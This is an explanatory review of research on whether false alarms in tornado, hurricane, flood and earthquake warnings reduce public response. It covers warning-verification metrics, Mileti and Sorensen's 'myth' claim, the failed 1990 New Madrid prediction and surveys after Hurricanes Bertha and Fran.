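# Does the cry-wolf effect exist? The evidence from disaster warnings

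## What a false alarm is and what the cry-wolf hypothesis claims

The cry-wolf effect is a fall in people's belief in a warning, or in their response to it, caused by earlier false alarms. The name comes from Aesop's fable of a shepherd boy who repeatedly brings villagers running for fun by shouting that a wolf is attacking the flock. When a wolf does come, they ignore his shouts. Researchers also call this the "false alarm effect", and Major and Atwood treat the two terms as synonyms in *Understanding the influence of the "cry wolf hypothesis" and "false alarm effect"*.

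The idea matters to any agency that warns the public of tornadoes, hurricanes or floods, because these agencies nearly always act on uncertain evidence. If the hypothesis is true, a false alarm wastes people's time and also makes the next warning less likely to protect them, so forecasters have a reason to hold back warnings they could otherwise issue early and often. Researchers disagree about whether it is true. In 1990 the disaster researchers Dennis Mileti and John Sorensen called the effect a myth, provided that officials explain why the earlier alarms were false. Several later studies of tornadoes found less response, or more casualties, where false alarms were common.

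Forecasters have tended to take the effect for granted. *False Alarms and Near Misses* (Mackie, 2023), a briefing note for University College London's Warning Research Centre, describes two incidents from October 2012, when Hurricane Sandy was approaching the northeastern United States. One resident told a reporter they feared people would stop paying attention after so many storms had come to nothing. The National Weather Service, the US government's forecasting agency, used its warning to ask anyone who thought the storm was over-hyped to err on the side of caution. These incidents are good evidence that people worry about the effect, but they do very little to show that it happens.

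### Breznitz's account

In *Cry Wolf*, the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz (1984) turned the fable into a testable hypothesis. In Breznitz's account, a false alarm damages credibility. When people brace for a danger that does not arrive, they take the next warning from the same source less seriously, feel less fear and do less to protect themselves. Mackie draws on the same book to add a social effect: people who acted on a false alarm can feel that they lost face, were foolish to believe it and wasted their preparations. This would make the loss of credibility greatest among those who followed the warning. But those who ignored it may change too, because they learned that ignoring it did them no harm.

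Breznitz treated the loss of credibility as something that could change. The book has chapters on the pacing of warnings, the probability of the threat and protective behavior under time pressure, and another on attempts to restore credibility by explaining what caused the false alarm. Mileti and Sorensen's verdict depends on such explanations, which were already under study in 1984.

The fable fits weather warnings poorly. The boy lies, whereas a forecaster who issues a false alarm has usually read real evidence and been unlucky. The villagers also find out at once that there is no wolf and can easily guess why the boy shouted, but people under a tornado warning often get neither piece of information. In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) point out that the weather service broadcasts its warnings widely but has no official or informal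 way to tell the public afterwards that a warning was false, or why.

### Hits, false alarms, missed events and all clears

A forecaster either warns or does not, and the event either happens or does not, so there are four possible outcomes. The table shows them for an invented season with 100 tornado warnings, 26 of which were followed by a tornado, and 10 tornadoes that struck without a warning.

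| | Tornado | No tornado |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Hit: 26 | False alarm: 74 |
| No warning | Missed event: 10 | All clear: no count |

Two ratios summarise the table. The false alarm ratio, or FAR, is the share of warnings that were false:

FAR = false alarms / (hits + false alarms) = 74 / (26 + 74) = 74%

The probability of detection is the share of events that had a warning:

Probability of detection = hits / (hits + missed events) = 26 / (26 + 10) = 72%

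Neither formula includes the all clears, because nobody can count how many times in a season a tornado failed to form and no one warned of it. The false alarm ratio is easily confused with the false alarm *rate*, which divides false alarms by all the occasions on which nothing happened and is therefore tiny for rare events. The same forecaster could have a false alarm ratio of 74% and a false alarm rate far below 1%, but only the ratio measures how often a warning turns out to be false.

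Changing the threshold for issuing a warning generally improves one ratio and worsens the other. Forecasters look for rotation inside a storm on radar, and a tornado is more likely when the signs are stronger. Suppose the forecaster in the example starts warning on weaker signs too. This adds 50 warnings and catches 5 of the 10 missed tornadoes. Hits rise to 31 and missed events fall to 5, so the probability of detection rises from 72% to 86%. But the other 45 new warnings are false, which brings the total to 119 false alarms in 150 warnings and raises the FAR from 74% to 79%. The FAR rises whenever the extra storms are less likely to produce a tornado than the ones already under warning, which is normally why the forecaster had left them out. Better radar or better science can improve both ratios at once.

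Forecasters in the United States seem to have done roughly the reverse after the spring of 2011, when a series of tornadoes included the one that devastated Joplin, Missouri. Bewley, Brinson and colleagues (2025), in *Independent Evaluation of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's National Weather Service*, found that detection and lead time both declined after that year while the FAR improved slightly. They could not establish the cause, but the pattern fits an explanation they take from a 2018 paper by Harold Brooks and James Correia, that forecasters were trying to reduce false alarms and so required stronger evidence before warning. Fewer warnings went out, and more tornadoes struck without one. Whether this trade-off was worthwhile depends largely on whether the cry-wolf effect is real. If false alarms do not make people less likely to respond to later warnings, forecasters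 gained very little by issuing fewer of them.

### How often American tornado warnings are false

The weather service issues a tornado warning when someone has sighted a tornado or radar indicates one, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Tornadoes* (2025). A tornado *watch* tells people that conditions favor tornadoes over a period of six to eight hours. A watch that passes without a tornado does not count toward the FAR for warnings, although a resident may well remember it as another false alarm.

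Trainor and colleagues put the FAR at 74% for the five years before their study, and more recent official figures suggest a similar level. According to Bewley and colleagues, the weather service now aims for a FAR of 71% or less, and it met its false alarm goal in 9 of the 12 fiscal years since 2011. About seven in ten American tornado warnings, then, are false alarms. AccuWeather, a commercial forecaster, counted 3,018 tornado warnings in 2025 and 3,636 in 2024, so at that ratio there are about 2,100 to 2,500 false tornado alarms a year.

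Local false alarm ratios vary a lot around the national figure. The weather service has 122 local forecast offices, and Bewley and colleagues found that the offices' average false alarm ratios differed even between places with similar numbers of tornadoes. They did not find out why, but suggest that training, experience and staffing may play a part. This variation is useful for research on the cry-wolf effect because otherwise similar communities have experienced different rates of false alarms.

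### Near misses

The table above classifies every warning as right or wrong, but many are partly right. If a tornado touches down a mile outside the warned area, or two minutes after the warning expires, the forecaster still read the storm well, and people had good reason to go to their basements. The warning officially counts as a false alarm, however, because no tornado touched down in the warned area while the warning was in force. Unless another warning covered it, the tornado also counts as a missed event, so one small error of place or time makes both ratios worse.

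Barnes, Gruntfest and colleagues objected to this in *False Alarms and Close Calls* (2007), arguing that hit-or-miss scoring gives forecasters no credit for a close call. They proposed a graded scale that runs from an event with no warning, through warnings that did too little, fitted the event or did too much, to a wholly false warning. On this scale, the warning for the tornado a mile outside the line would be flawed rather than false.

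The US weather service gives partial credit for detecting a tornado, but its FAR counts each warning as either a false alarm or not. Bewley and colleagues explain that, to measure detection, the service divides each tornado's track into one-minute segments, works out what share of them had a warning, and averages that share over all tornadoes in the year. A tornado with a warning for half its life therefore counts as half detected.

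Even with a graded scale, someone has to decide how closely an event must match a warning to count as near. In Canada, the Northern Tornadoes Project's *2025 Tornado Warning Performance Assessment* (2025) deliberately applies a relaxed rule when it matches tornadoes to warnings, and a stricter rule would produce worse scores from the same storms. Researchers also define the terms differently. Mackie uses "near miss" for an event that came without a warning and could have done harm but did not. This is almost the opposite of a "close call" as Barnes and colleagues use the term, which is an event that was warned of and nearly happened, so a claim that "near misses make people complacent" could be about either.

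Residents do not count false alarms the way the agency does. Because a tornado is narrow, it misses most people in the warned area even when the warning is correct, and some of them may consider the warning a false alarm. Others consider a warning justified because hail broke their windows, even though no tornado occurred and the agency recorded a false alarm. When Trainor and colleagues asked members of the public to define a false alarm in their own words, the definitions varied widely. The weather service also does not actively tell people the false alarm ratio for their area, so they form an impression from the weather and warnings they remember. This impression is called the perceived false alarm ratio, and there is no particular reason to expect it to match the recorded one.

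The term "false alarm" fits some warnings better than others. Mackie compares a warning to fire insurance, which was not a mistake just because the house never burned down. This seems right for a warning that gives a 30% chance of a tornado, which is not wrong when no tornado comes. The comparison works less well for American tornado warnings, which Trainor and colleagues note are deterministic. These warnings name an area and a period and tell people to shelter, without giving a probability. If no tornado comes, a reader who took the warning at face value can reasonably feel that it was wrong.

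### Belief, intention, action and casualties

The cry-wolf hypothesis is a chain of claims: false alarms lower credibility, lower credibility leads to less protective action, and less protective action leads to more deaths and injuries when the event comes. Any of these links can fail. A family tired of false alarms may still go down to the basement when the siren sounds, because it takes ten minutes and costs nothing. People may also stop responding for reasons other than lost trust. For example, a family that trusts the forecasters may refuse a third evacuation in one season because hotel bills from the first two used up its savings. The meaning of a study's finding that false alarms did or did not matter therefore depends heavily on whether the study measured credibility, protective action, or casualties.

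Belief in the source is the easiest thing to ask about. Researchers can survey people on whether they trust the weather service and how accurate they think it is. The answers are directly relevant to Breznitz's mechanism, but alone they don't show whether people would act differently.

Stated intention is what people say they would do if a warning came. Researchers can give everyone the same hypothetical warning, which makes their answers easier to compare. But it is easy to say you would take shelter when you are not in danger, and people may not do so when a real warning comes.

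Reported action is what people say they did during an actual warning. This gets much closer to the question, but it relies on people's memory and their willingness to admit that they did nothing. Trainor and colleagues tried to limit memory errors by finishing their data collection within a month of each event. Such surveys are almost the only source of this information. Bewley and colleagues found that the weather service has no data on how the public responds to its messages, and officials told them that it lacked the staff and resources to measure this formally.

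Warnings exist to prevent deaths and injuries, and casualty records do not depend on people remembering what they did. But casualties are also the measure furthest removed from the decision to take shelter. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, the weather service's parent agency, made this point in its reply to Bewley and colleagues: fewer than 1.5% of tornadoes kill anyone, and half of the deadly ones kill a single person. A typical American year has roughly 1,200 tornadoes, so at most about 18 are deadly. In each of those, the effect of heeding or ignoring a warning is hard to separate from the effects of wind strength and access to a basement.

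## The case that explained false alarms do little harm

The best-known argument that the cry-wolf effect is a myth comes from *Communication of Emergency Public Warnings* (1990), a report for the US Federal Emergency Management Agency. Mileti and Sorensen reviewed more than 200 studies of warning systems and public response, covering hazards from floods and hurricanes to nuclear accidents. They listed the "cry wolf" syndrome among several popular beliefs that they believed field research contradicted, including the idea that the public panics when it hears a warning.

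They were worried about delayed warnings. In past emergencies, people who detected a hazard were slow to tell emergency managers because they feared being wrong, and some officials then waited to warn the public until they felt surer. If the cry-wolf effect is weak or absent, believing in it does harm by encouraging these delays.

### What Mileti and Sorensen claimed

According to Mileti and Sorensen, earlier false alarms do not make people respond less if officials have explained why those alarms were false. They add that an explained false alarm may even help, by making people more aware of the hazard and better able to understand the next warning. Suppose a town evacuates for a flood that stops a foot below the top of the levee. Residents now know which roads to take, and if officials tell them how close the water came, they also learn that the danger was real.

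But Mileti and Sorensen call it obvious that people would respond less if false alarms were frequent, nobody tried to explain them and responding was a burden. So the claim is much narrower than the word "myth" suggests.

It is also ambiguous. Mileti and Sorensen join the three conditions with "and", which suggests that false alarms do damage only when all three hold, but they may have meant that false alarms do some damage when any one of them holds. The difference matters for American tornado warnings. Most of these are false and go unexplained, but sheltering in a basement takes little time or effort. False tornado alarms should therefore do little harm if all three conditions are necessary, but should reduce response if one is enough.

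Mileti and Sorensen also write that officials hesitate to issue warnings because they fear panic, economic costs or a loss of credibility, and that these fears rarely prove valid. They say people tolerate a false alarm if there was a sound scientific reason both for the warning and for its failure. For example, they put the false alarm rate for hurricane evacuation warnings (a false alarm ratio in this report's terms) at 70%, and say people are willing to evacuate needlessly that often to be sure of leaving when it matters. They advise officials "when in doubt, warn", partly because they consider failing to warn of a disaster worse than giving a false alarm.

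The argument about relative costs can hold even if the cry-wolf effect is real. Ardid, Dempsey and colleagues (2026) apply it to volcanoes in *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts*. In their main calculation for Whakaari in New Zealand, where an eruption killed 22 people in 2019, each false alarm costs $0.5 million and one missed eruption in five causes a loss of $20 million. The average missed eruption therefore costs $4 million, as much as eight false alarms. They estimate that acting on their forecasts would have cut losses by more than 30% at Whakaari and, despite 40 false alarms, by about 90% at Ontake in Japan.

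These savings depend on people acting on the alerts, and Ardid and colleagues recommend more cautious warnings only if officials can maintain compliance and trust. If repeated false alarms halved the response, a correct warning would prevent only about $2 million of losses on the same figures, enough to pay for four false alarms instead of eight. The extra false alarms would also weaken the response to warnings that officials would have issued anyway. "When in doubt, warn" can therefore still make sense if the cry-wolf effect is modest, but perhaps not if it is large.

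### The objection to the word "myth"

In *Crying Wolf*, which reports research on Australian bushfires, Mackie (2011) sharply criticizes a later text in which Sorensen called the effect a myth but explained that false alarms do not *always* reduce the response to warnings. This implies that they sometimes do. The criticism applies at least as well to the 1990 report, which describes when response would fall. Mackie also cites the sociologist Joanne Nigg, for whom a "myth" can be a culture's way of explaining events and not necessarily a fiction. Sociologists may accept this use of the word, but an emergency manager who reads that the cry-wolf effect is a myth will surely conclude that it does not exist.

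In the doctoral thesis that followed, *Warning Fatigue*, Mackie (2013) argued that disaster theorists had presumed the effect was a myth. The limited research behind this view dealt with disasters that arrive quickly. Bushfire agencies, by contrast, repeat warnings for months, and a major disaster follows only once every ten or twenty years. Mackie interviewed people in fire-prone areas, built a questionnaire to measure warning fatigue, and tracked the answers over the fire season from November 2011 to April 2012. The measure has five parts: trust and credibility, over-warning, false alarms, scepticism and helplessness.

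Bushfire CRC, the research centre that funded the thesis, published a summary titled *Warning fatigue is not a myth*. The summary reports that fatigue made people pay less attention to bushfire warnings and affected their response. However, fatigue was highest at the start of the season and then fell, which surprised the researchers. A simple cry-wolf effect doesn't easily explain this pattern, because fatigue caused by failed warnings should have grown over the season. Mackie attributes the early fatigue to media stories over the winter, which he argues had tired people of the subject before the first official warning.

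Warning fatigue is therefore broader than the cry-wolf effect, because people can tire of hearing about fires without ever having experienced a false alarm. Mackie's findings are a good reason to stop telling officials that the public never tires of warnings, but they are weaker evidence that false alarms cause this fatigue.

### What the 1990 review rests on

Mileti and Sorensen cite no study in the two passages where they dismiss the cry-wolf effect and describe the public's tolerance. An appendix lists the factors researchers had linked to each step between hearing a warning and acting on it, with references for each, but it has no entry for earlier false alarms, explained or unexplained. A lack of any effect would not account for the omission, because the appendix also seems to include null results, marking factors such as age with a separate symbol.

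The nearest entries are "habituation" and "hazard experience." Mileti and Sorensen cite five references linking habituation to less response. They cite about twenty works linking hazard experience to more response and one, Breznitz's *Cry Wolf*, linking it to less, though they also cite *Cry Wolf* for more. But hazard experience can mean having lived through a real flood or storm, which is nearly the opposite of a false alarm.

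One entry in the appendix supports part of the cry-wolf hypothesis. Mileti and Sorensen cite ten works that link a credible source to a greater response. If false alarms damage credibility, these works give good reason to expect that they reduce response too. The remaining questions are whether false alarms damage credibility and whether an explanation prevents this, and the appendix has no evidence on either.

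Mileti and Sorensen could still be right. They knew this research very well, and their view may be a fair expert judgment. But readers could easily take "more than 200 studies" in the abstract to mean that many of them tested the effect of explained false alarms, and the appendix does not support that.

The hurricane figure doesn't fill the gap, because it measures how often evacuation warnings prove false, not how many people left each time. A coastal town might receive three evacuation orders, all false. In one scenario, 60% of residents leave every time. In another, 60% leave the first time, 50% the second and 40% the third. The false alarms are the same in both scenarios, and in both many people still evacuate without complaint, but only the second has a cry-wolf effect. To detect it, a researcher would have to track the response from one alarm to the next, or compare the town with a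 similar one that had fewer false alarms. Even then, part of the fall might come from the burden of evacuating rather than from lost belief in the warnings. Tolerance of false alarms also doesn't show that people will keep evacuating, since they can forgive the forecaster for the last evacuation and still stay at home for the next.

### Evidence from surveys

*Public Perceptions of Flash Flood False Alarms* (Barnes, 2006) reports a survey of people living in or beside the floodplains of Denver, Colorado. Researchers posted a questionnaire to 2,800 people, and the analysis covers 419 who replied. Of these, 78% said they would prefer more warnings even if that meant more false alarms or close calls, and 77% disagreed that one or two such events would reduce their confidence in future warnings. About a third of those aged 18 to 35 said that one or two false alarms would reduce their confidence,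 compared with about a tenth of those over 75.

Barnes concludes that the survey does not confirm the conventional wisdom about false alarms. This seems fair, but the survey measured attitudes, and Barnes acknowledges that what people say they would do can differ from what they do. Only 16.5% of those contacted replied, and those who did may well value warnings more than their neighbors do. The question about preferring more warnings also began with a reminder that flash floods are hard to predict, which gave respondents a reason to excuse forecasters' errors. Nearly a quarter of the sample said that just one or two false alarms would reduce their confidence, and a drop in confidence among that share of a floodplain's residents would be a serious problem for a flood agency. The survey did not compare explained with unexplained false alarms, so it cannot test Mileti and Sorensen's condition.

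A false alarm in Israel came closer to a test. On October 26, 2024, the country's earthquake warning system mistook a planned military explosion for a magnitude 5.2 earthquake and sent its first public alert, which reached more than a million people. Elbaz, El-Hai and Zitun reported in *Explosions in Lebanon prompt false earthquake alerts in northern Israel* that some people in Haifa received messages telling them to reach safety within a minute. The Geological Survey of Israel explained the mistake the same day.

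Yagoda-Biran, Nof and Zwebner (2026), in *Monitoring public reaction to an unnecessary earthquake early warning alert*, surveyed 1,043 people shortly after the false alert. It had reached only part of the country, so they could compare people who received it with people who did not. The public remained largely motivated to follow earthquake alerts and was fairly tolerant of false ones, though less so than of false missile alerts, which Israelis had been living with for a year. *Public preferences and expectations from an earthquake early warning alert*, by the same researchers, compared answers given after the false alert with surveys from 2022 and 2023. People's preference for urgent alerts over later, more certain ones had not changed significantly.

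This gives some support to Mileti and Sorensen's view, and it is better evidence than the Denver survey because the false alarm really happened. But the study measured motivation and tolerance, not what the same people did at the next earthquake alert, and it covered only one false alarm. It also compared people who received the alert with people who did not, so it cannot show whether the Geological Survey's explanation made people more tolerant.

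Other surveys suggest that people often forgive mistaken alerts. During the 2025 Los Angeles fires, an alert went to the whole county by mistake. In *From fire to fault*, Husker, Vaiciulyte and colleagues (2025) found that it had little effect on trust in the phone alert system, and that the unhappiest people were those who had to evacuate and got their alert late or never. But people who forgive errors may still not act on alerts. Fallou et al. (2022) studied users of a voluntary earthquake warning system who tolerated false, late and missed alerts and mostly found the system useful, yet only a minority took protective action when an alert came.

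### Experiments on explanation

Researchers could settle the matter by giving everyone the same series of false alarms, explaining them to a randomly chosen half of the participants, and then seeing who acts on a further warning. Nobody seems to have done this for public disaster warnings. The closest experiments each leave out an important part of this design.

*Are we safe yet?* (2025) describes an online experiment in which 815 residents of Portland, Oregon, read an emergency alert about an earthquake, a wildfire or a bomb threat. Some then saw a follow-up message, and they rated the alerting body as more credible and more transparent, and felt less fear and anger, than those who saw none. On many measures, telling people that the danger was over and what they could now do worked better than telling them only that the alert had expired or that officials had cancelled it. But the emergencies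 were hypothetical, the alerts were not specifically false alarms, and the experiment measured opinions of the sender rather than response to a later warning.

The evidence on behavior comes from a driving simulator study, *The influence of distraction and driving context on driver response* (Lees and Lee, 2007), which tested a collision warning system that was sometimes wrong. Some drivers got random alarms that they could see no reason for, which reduced both their trust and their compliance. Others got alarms in situations that the system classified as hazardous but the driver did not. These unnecessary but understandable alarms increased trust and compliance in later events, which is close to Mileti and Sorensen's suggestion that an explained false alarm can help.

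The driving experiment is limited evidence about disaster warnings. A driver can see through the windscreen what set off the alarm, whereas a resident usually has to take an official's word for it. Braking is also much easier than leaving home for two days. The experiment makes it plausible that people keep responding to warnings if they understand why an earlier one was a false alarm, but it does not show that a press release would give them that understanding.

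A false earthquake alert in Ridgecrest, California, in May 2020 shows how a follow-up message can go wrong. The US Geological Survey (USGS) has developed follow-up messages for its ShakeAlert warning system because scientists and emergency managers worry that false alerts may damage trust. The Ridgecrest message, as Insurance Journal (2023) quotes it, told people that the USGS had cancelled the alert and was investigating, and ended, "If you protected yourself, well done." For *Public perceptions of U.S. earthquake early warning post-alert messages*, Sutton, Wood and colleagues (2023) interviewed 40 people in the community and then held focus groups elsewhere in Southern California. The mention of an investigation confused people, and most disliked the compliment. They most wanted a plain statement that they were safe. The study measured perceptions, not later action, but it suggests that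 an agency should tell people whether they are in danger before it explains its mistake.

### Explaining afterwards and admitting doubt beforehand

Explaining a false alarm is different from saying in advance that a warning may prove false. *False Alarms and Near Misses* separately advises agencies to include uncertainty in every warning and to give the public the reasons for false alarms. An explanation is meant to repair credibility after the event, whereas stating uncertainty beforehand changes what people are told to expect, so agencies may lose less credibility if nothing happens. Evidence that one works is therefore not evidence that the other does. Barnes's question opens with a reminder that floods are hard to predict, which is closer to admitting doubt beforehand than to explaining an error.

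Mileti and Sorensen advise officials to warn early, match the content of a warning to the likelihood of the event and revise it as things change. They also advise a confident or certain tone, and their appendix links certainty to greater belief in a warning. Officials can do both if they are frank about the odds and firm about what to do. When a dam is in danger, for example, they could say that it will probably hold but that people should leave now. That message is hard to write, though, and an official who omits the odds to get more people out will have more to explain if the dam holds.

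## What people believed and did when a predicted disaster did not come

Researchers can look for a cry-wolf effect by surveying people before and after a widely believed prediction of disaster fails. They were able to do this in the central United States in 1990. Iben Browning, a business consultant with a doctorate in zoology, had predicted a major earthquake in the New Madrid region of Missouri around December 3. Nearly all seismologists rejected the prediction, but many people prepared for it.

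### How Browning's prediction gained belief

*Responses to Iben Browning's Prediction of a 1990 New Madrid, Missouri, Earthquake* (Spence, Herrmann and colleagues, 1993) reconstructs the episode, largely from press clippings. Browning gave a 50% chance of an earthquake of magnitude 6.5 to 7.5 near New Madrid on December 2 or 3, 1990, give or take two days. His reason was that the Moon and Sun would then be pulling unusually hard on the Earth's crust. But the pull had been almost exactly as strong on dates in 1964 and 1982, when no significant earthquake occurred. Spence and colleagues put the ordinary chance of a magnitude 7 earthquake there in any given two days at about 1 in 60,000.

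The prediction was easy to believe, though. Enormous earthquakes had struck the region in 1811 and 1812. Browning also claimed to have predicted the 1989 earthquake that damaged San Francisco, although a transcript of his talk mentions only "several earthquakes around the world" at about that time. He had the support of David Stewart, who had a doctorate in geophysics and ran an earthquake center at Southeast Missouri State University. Stewart vouched for Browning's record in a memo that led to a newspaper story headlined "Quake Prediction Taken Seriously". Reporters did not reveal until late October that Stewart had promoted a psychic's earthquake predictions in the 1970s.

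Individual seismologists spoke out early, but the official response was slow. The national council that evaluates earthquake predictions at first considered this one too insignificant to examine, and the US Geological Survey did not ask it for a full evaluation until September 20. That month a magnitude 4.7 earthquake struck near Cape Girardeau. Interest kept building after that, recalled the seismologist Robert Herrmann, quoted by KBIA (2020). The Indiana University Media School's *How the media covered the "earthquake"* describes a loop in which newspapers reported the prediction, people bought insurance and officials held drills, and newspapers then reported the insurance purchases and drills.

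Missouri homeowners spent nearly $22 million adding earthquake cover to their policies, according to Spence and colleagues. The insurer State Farm received about 2,000 applications a day in the state before December 3 and about 50 a day afterwards. A Red Cross chapter in the St. Louis area nearly ran out of its 230,000 preparedness guides. Schools closed, and up to 40,000 Missouri students were absent on December 3. An opinion piece in the Southeast Missourian, *Browning, Stewart took us for ride with quake forecast*, explains that schools would receive less state funding if they stayed open for a handful of students. No earthquake of magnitude 6 or more struck anywhere between November 25 and December 10.

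### What Atwood and Major found

In *Exploring the "Cry Wolf" Hypothesis* (1998), Erwin Atwood and Ann Marie Major asked whether a failed disaster prediction leads people to discount later warnings. According to the paper's abstract, reproduced in Mileti, Bandy and colleagues' *Annotated Bibliography for Public Risk Communication on Warnings for Public Protective Actions* (2006), 46.7% of panel respondents said they would pay less attention to a future earthquake prediction and 16.7% said they would pay more. Atwood and Major concluded that the failed prediction had produced a false alarm effect, as earlier experiments had suggested it would.

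The panel is probably one that the same researchers describe in related papers. They surveyed 629 people in Cape Girardeau in November 1990, just before the predicted date, and 496 in February 1991. Of these, 290 answered both times. The abstract mentions a false earthquake warning and a panel but not the town or the sample size, so the match is not certain.

For every person who expected to pay more attention, nearly three expected to pay less, which is fairly strong evidence of a loss of belief. But the question was about future earthquake *predictions*, which scientists had been urging people to ignore. In September 1990 the geophysicist Douglas Wiens had told readers of the *St. Louis Post-Dispatch* to disregard any prediction that named a date, because nobody could predict the date of an earthquake. A resident who accepted this by February would count as an example of the false alarm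 effect, even though they had only learned something true. It would be much more worrying if residents also paid less attention to tornado warnings or to official advice about earthquakes, but the 46.7% figure doesn't measure that.

Mileti and colleagues summarize the finding more strongly, writing that people who have experienced cancelled warnings are less likely to believe and respond to warning messages. The claim is surprising coming from Mileti, sixteen years after the report that listed the cry-wolf effect among popular myths. It also goes beyond the figures in the abstract, which measure how much attention people said they would pay, not how they responded to an actual warning.

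It is also unclear whom people stopped believing. In *Changes in media credibility when a predicted disaster doesn't happen*, Major and Atwood (1997) report that some people came to rate news about the prediction as more believable, some rated it as less believable, and others did not change their rating. They interpret this using a psychological theory that people under threat hold on to illusions of well-being that can help them adapt. According to the 1998 abstract, the media contributed substantially to the false alarm effect but escaped blame for it. However, a seismologist told Martello, in *Seismologists Grumble About "Quack" Quake Predictions*, that seismologists were "very angry with the news media".

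These mixed ratings do not fit well with Breznitz's account, in which a false alarm should damage its source's credibility. The ratings may have been mixed because newspapers had carried both the prediction and the seismologists' denials, so readers could remember the newspapers as either wrong or right.

The sociologist John Farley carried out four surveys before and after the predicted date to find out whether awareness and preparedness lasted. According to a grant abstract on Grantome that appears to describe the same project, the surveys covered the St. Louis area, Cape Girardeau and Sikeston, and ran from six weeks before the date until more than two years after it. This is a much longer follow-up than the Cape Girardeau panel, which ended in February.

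But preparedness is a poor measure of the cry-wolf effect. A family that bolted its bookcases to the wall in November 1990 is still prepared, even if it has decided to ignore all future predictions. The collapse in State Farm's applications does not show that people had lost faith in warnings either, because many of those who wanted cover had already bought it and the deadline had passed.

### The limits of a single failed prediction

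Browning had no standing in earthquake science, so this case is a poor guide to official warnings. Mileti and Sorensen say that public tolerance depends on a sound scientific basis, which his prediction also lacked. Seismologists did explain what was wrong with it, mostly before the date, but their explanation gave people a good reason to ignore the next such prediction. The loss of attention that Atwood and Major found is therefore not really evidence against Mileti and Sorensen.

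Only 46% of the panel members interviewed in November answered again in February, and the other 339 may also have reacted differently. The panel would understate the effect if some dropped out because they felt foolish about their stockpiles and didn't want to discuss them, but it could exaggerate the effect if those who dropped out had never cared about the prediction.

The most serious gap is that Cape Girardeau had only one alarm. No official earthquake warning followed, so the researchers could measure only what people said about a hypothetical second one. Turner, Nigg and colleagues (1980) had already written in *Community Response to Earthquake Threat in Southern California* that a conclusive test would need at least two alarms of equal intensity and credibility, separated in time but in otherwise similar conditions, and that researchers would have to measure the response to each.

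### Waiting for an earthquake in southern California

Turner's team could not run this test either, but they followed public opinion for much longer. In February 1976 southern Californians learned of the Uplift, a swelling of the ground that might precede a great earthquake. In April the scientist James Whitcomb announced a "hypothesis test" that implied a damaging earthquake within a year, but he withdrew it in December. Henry Minturn, who falsely claimed scientific credentials, forecast an earthquake for December 20, and the day passed quietly. The warning based on the Uplift had no end date, so Turner's team called it a "slowly developing" false alarm, meaning that the warnings of 1976 looked a little more mistaken with each quiet month.

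They had reasons to doubt that this would make people cynical. The one they took most seriously was that a false alarm can make the danger feel real and give people practice in responding. They cited a study of Port Jervis, where people heard false rumors that the dam above the city had broken and did not act on them. When people later heard the same story in what they mistook for an official warning, many evacuated.

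In the first survey, in early 1977, 43.4% of respondents thought a damaging earthquake would definitely or probably strike within twelve months. The team carried out four more rounds by the end of 1978, each with a new sample of 500 adults, and in three of them also re-interviewed earlier respondents. Expectation, fear and concern fell between early and mid-1977 and then stayed roughly level. Belief did not fall when the twelve months ran out in early 1978, although it should have if failed expectations cause disillusionment. People's estimates of how accurately scientists could already predict earthquakes rose, contrary to what the cry-wolf hypothesis implies.

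The number of people who said they did not know whether an earthquake was likely did keep rising. Turner and colleagues suggest that this growing uncertainty may be the truer false alarm effect. They also tested whether people lost belief faster if, for example, they viewed science less favorably or had less experience of earthquakes. The data supported none of these hypotheses, and the researchers concluded that most people had probably not experienced the period as a false alarm.

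One of Turner and colleagues' comparisons is less reassuring, because it might show a small cry-wolf effect. Among people who remembered a failed or withdrawn prediction, the share expecting a damaging earthquake within a year fell from 46.5% in February 1977 to 38.1% at the end of 1978. Among those who remembered none, it fell only from 35.2% to 34.5%. The evidence is weak, though. The people who remembered a failure started with higher expectations and had further to fall, the groups numbered only about 200 and 140, and Turner and colleagues did not test the difference for statistical significance.

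Turner and colleagues prefer a different explanation for the changes, that people judge an uncertain threat by how much others talk about it. The share who said their concern had recently grown fell by 19.8 percentage points among people who thought media coverage had declined, and by 9.8 points among everyone else. Something similar could have happened in Missouri after the news crews left New Madrid.

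The study probably started too late to settle the matter. The first interviews took place about a year after the announcement of the Uplift and shortly after Minturn's date had passed, so the sharpest loss of belief may already have happened. Many respondents also seem to have treated the 1976 announcements as preliminary and expected scientists to issue a short-term warning when it was time to act, so they would have had little reason to see the announcements as false alarms.

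### Two hurricanes that missed South Carolina

Hurricanes Bertha and Fran came closer to the test that Turner's team described. In July and September 1996 the governor of South Carolina ordered almost identical evacuations of the coast, but both storms came ashore in North Carolina. Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter studied how residents responded, and Dow presented the results in *Crying Wolf: Repeat Response to Hurricane Evacuation Warnings* (1998). Less than two weeks after Fran, interviewers questioned 128 people in Hilton Head and 143 in Myrtle Beach at the entrances of large grocery and discount stores.

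Of these, 42% had evacuated for Bertha and 60% for Fran, so the response rose after a false alarm. Dow also reports that 76% did the same thing both times. If everyone answered for both storms, about 21% left only for Fran, 3% left only for Bertha and 39% left both times. More than nine in ten of those who evacuated needlessly for Bertha would then have evacuated again two months later. This estimate is approximate because the interviewers accepted people who had been in the area for just one of the storms, but it is consistent with Earl Baker's 1991 review of surveys from at least twelve hurricanes. According to the abstract in Mileti and colleagues, Baker found that the great majority of people who evacuate unnecessarily will still leave in future threats.

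The rise does not prove that the false alarm did no harm, because Fran was the stronger storm and gave people more reason to leave. Hilton Head also has only one road off the island, and a traffic jam during Bertha led some residents to wait. They stayed once it became clear that the storm was heading farther north. The interviews cannot rule out the possibility that 65% would have left for Fran if Bertha had never happened.

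When asked whether they would evacuate for another hurricane, 48% of respondents said it depended, 21% said no and the rest said yes. Only a few of those who said no gave the recent misses as a reason. More of them believed their home was safe, and 81% had stayed home for both Bertha and Fran, so most had not made a wasted trip. Dow concluded that "crying wolf" had played only a minor role.

These false alarms were also unusually easy to forgive. *Hurricanes Bertha and Fran in North and South Carolina* (Baker, 1997) reports that Fran caused $1.275 billion of insured losses in North Carolina and $20 million in South Carolina. Residents who had driven inland could see from the news, with little need for officials to explain, that the danger was real and the storm had gone elsewhere. People under a false tornado warning often get no such evidence, which is one reason to expect different results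 from the tornado studies.

Dow reports a significant loss of credibility for government officials. Only about 6% to 8% of respondents named the governor's office as a reliable source, compared with 15% to 18% for the Weather Channel. However, the interviewers asked about both storms after the second and had no measure from before Bertha, so officials' credibility may have been this low all along.

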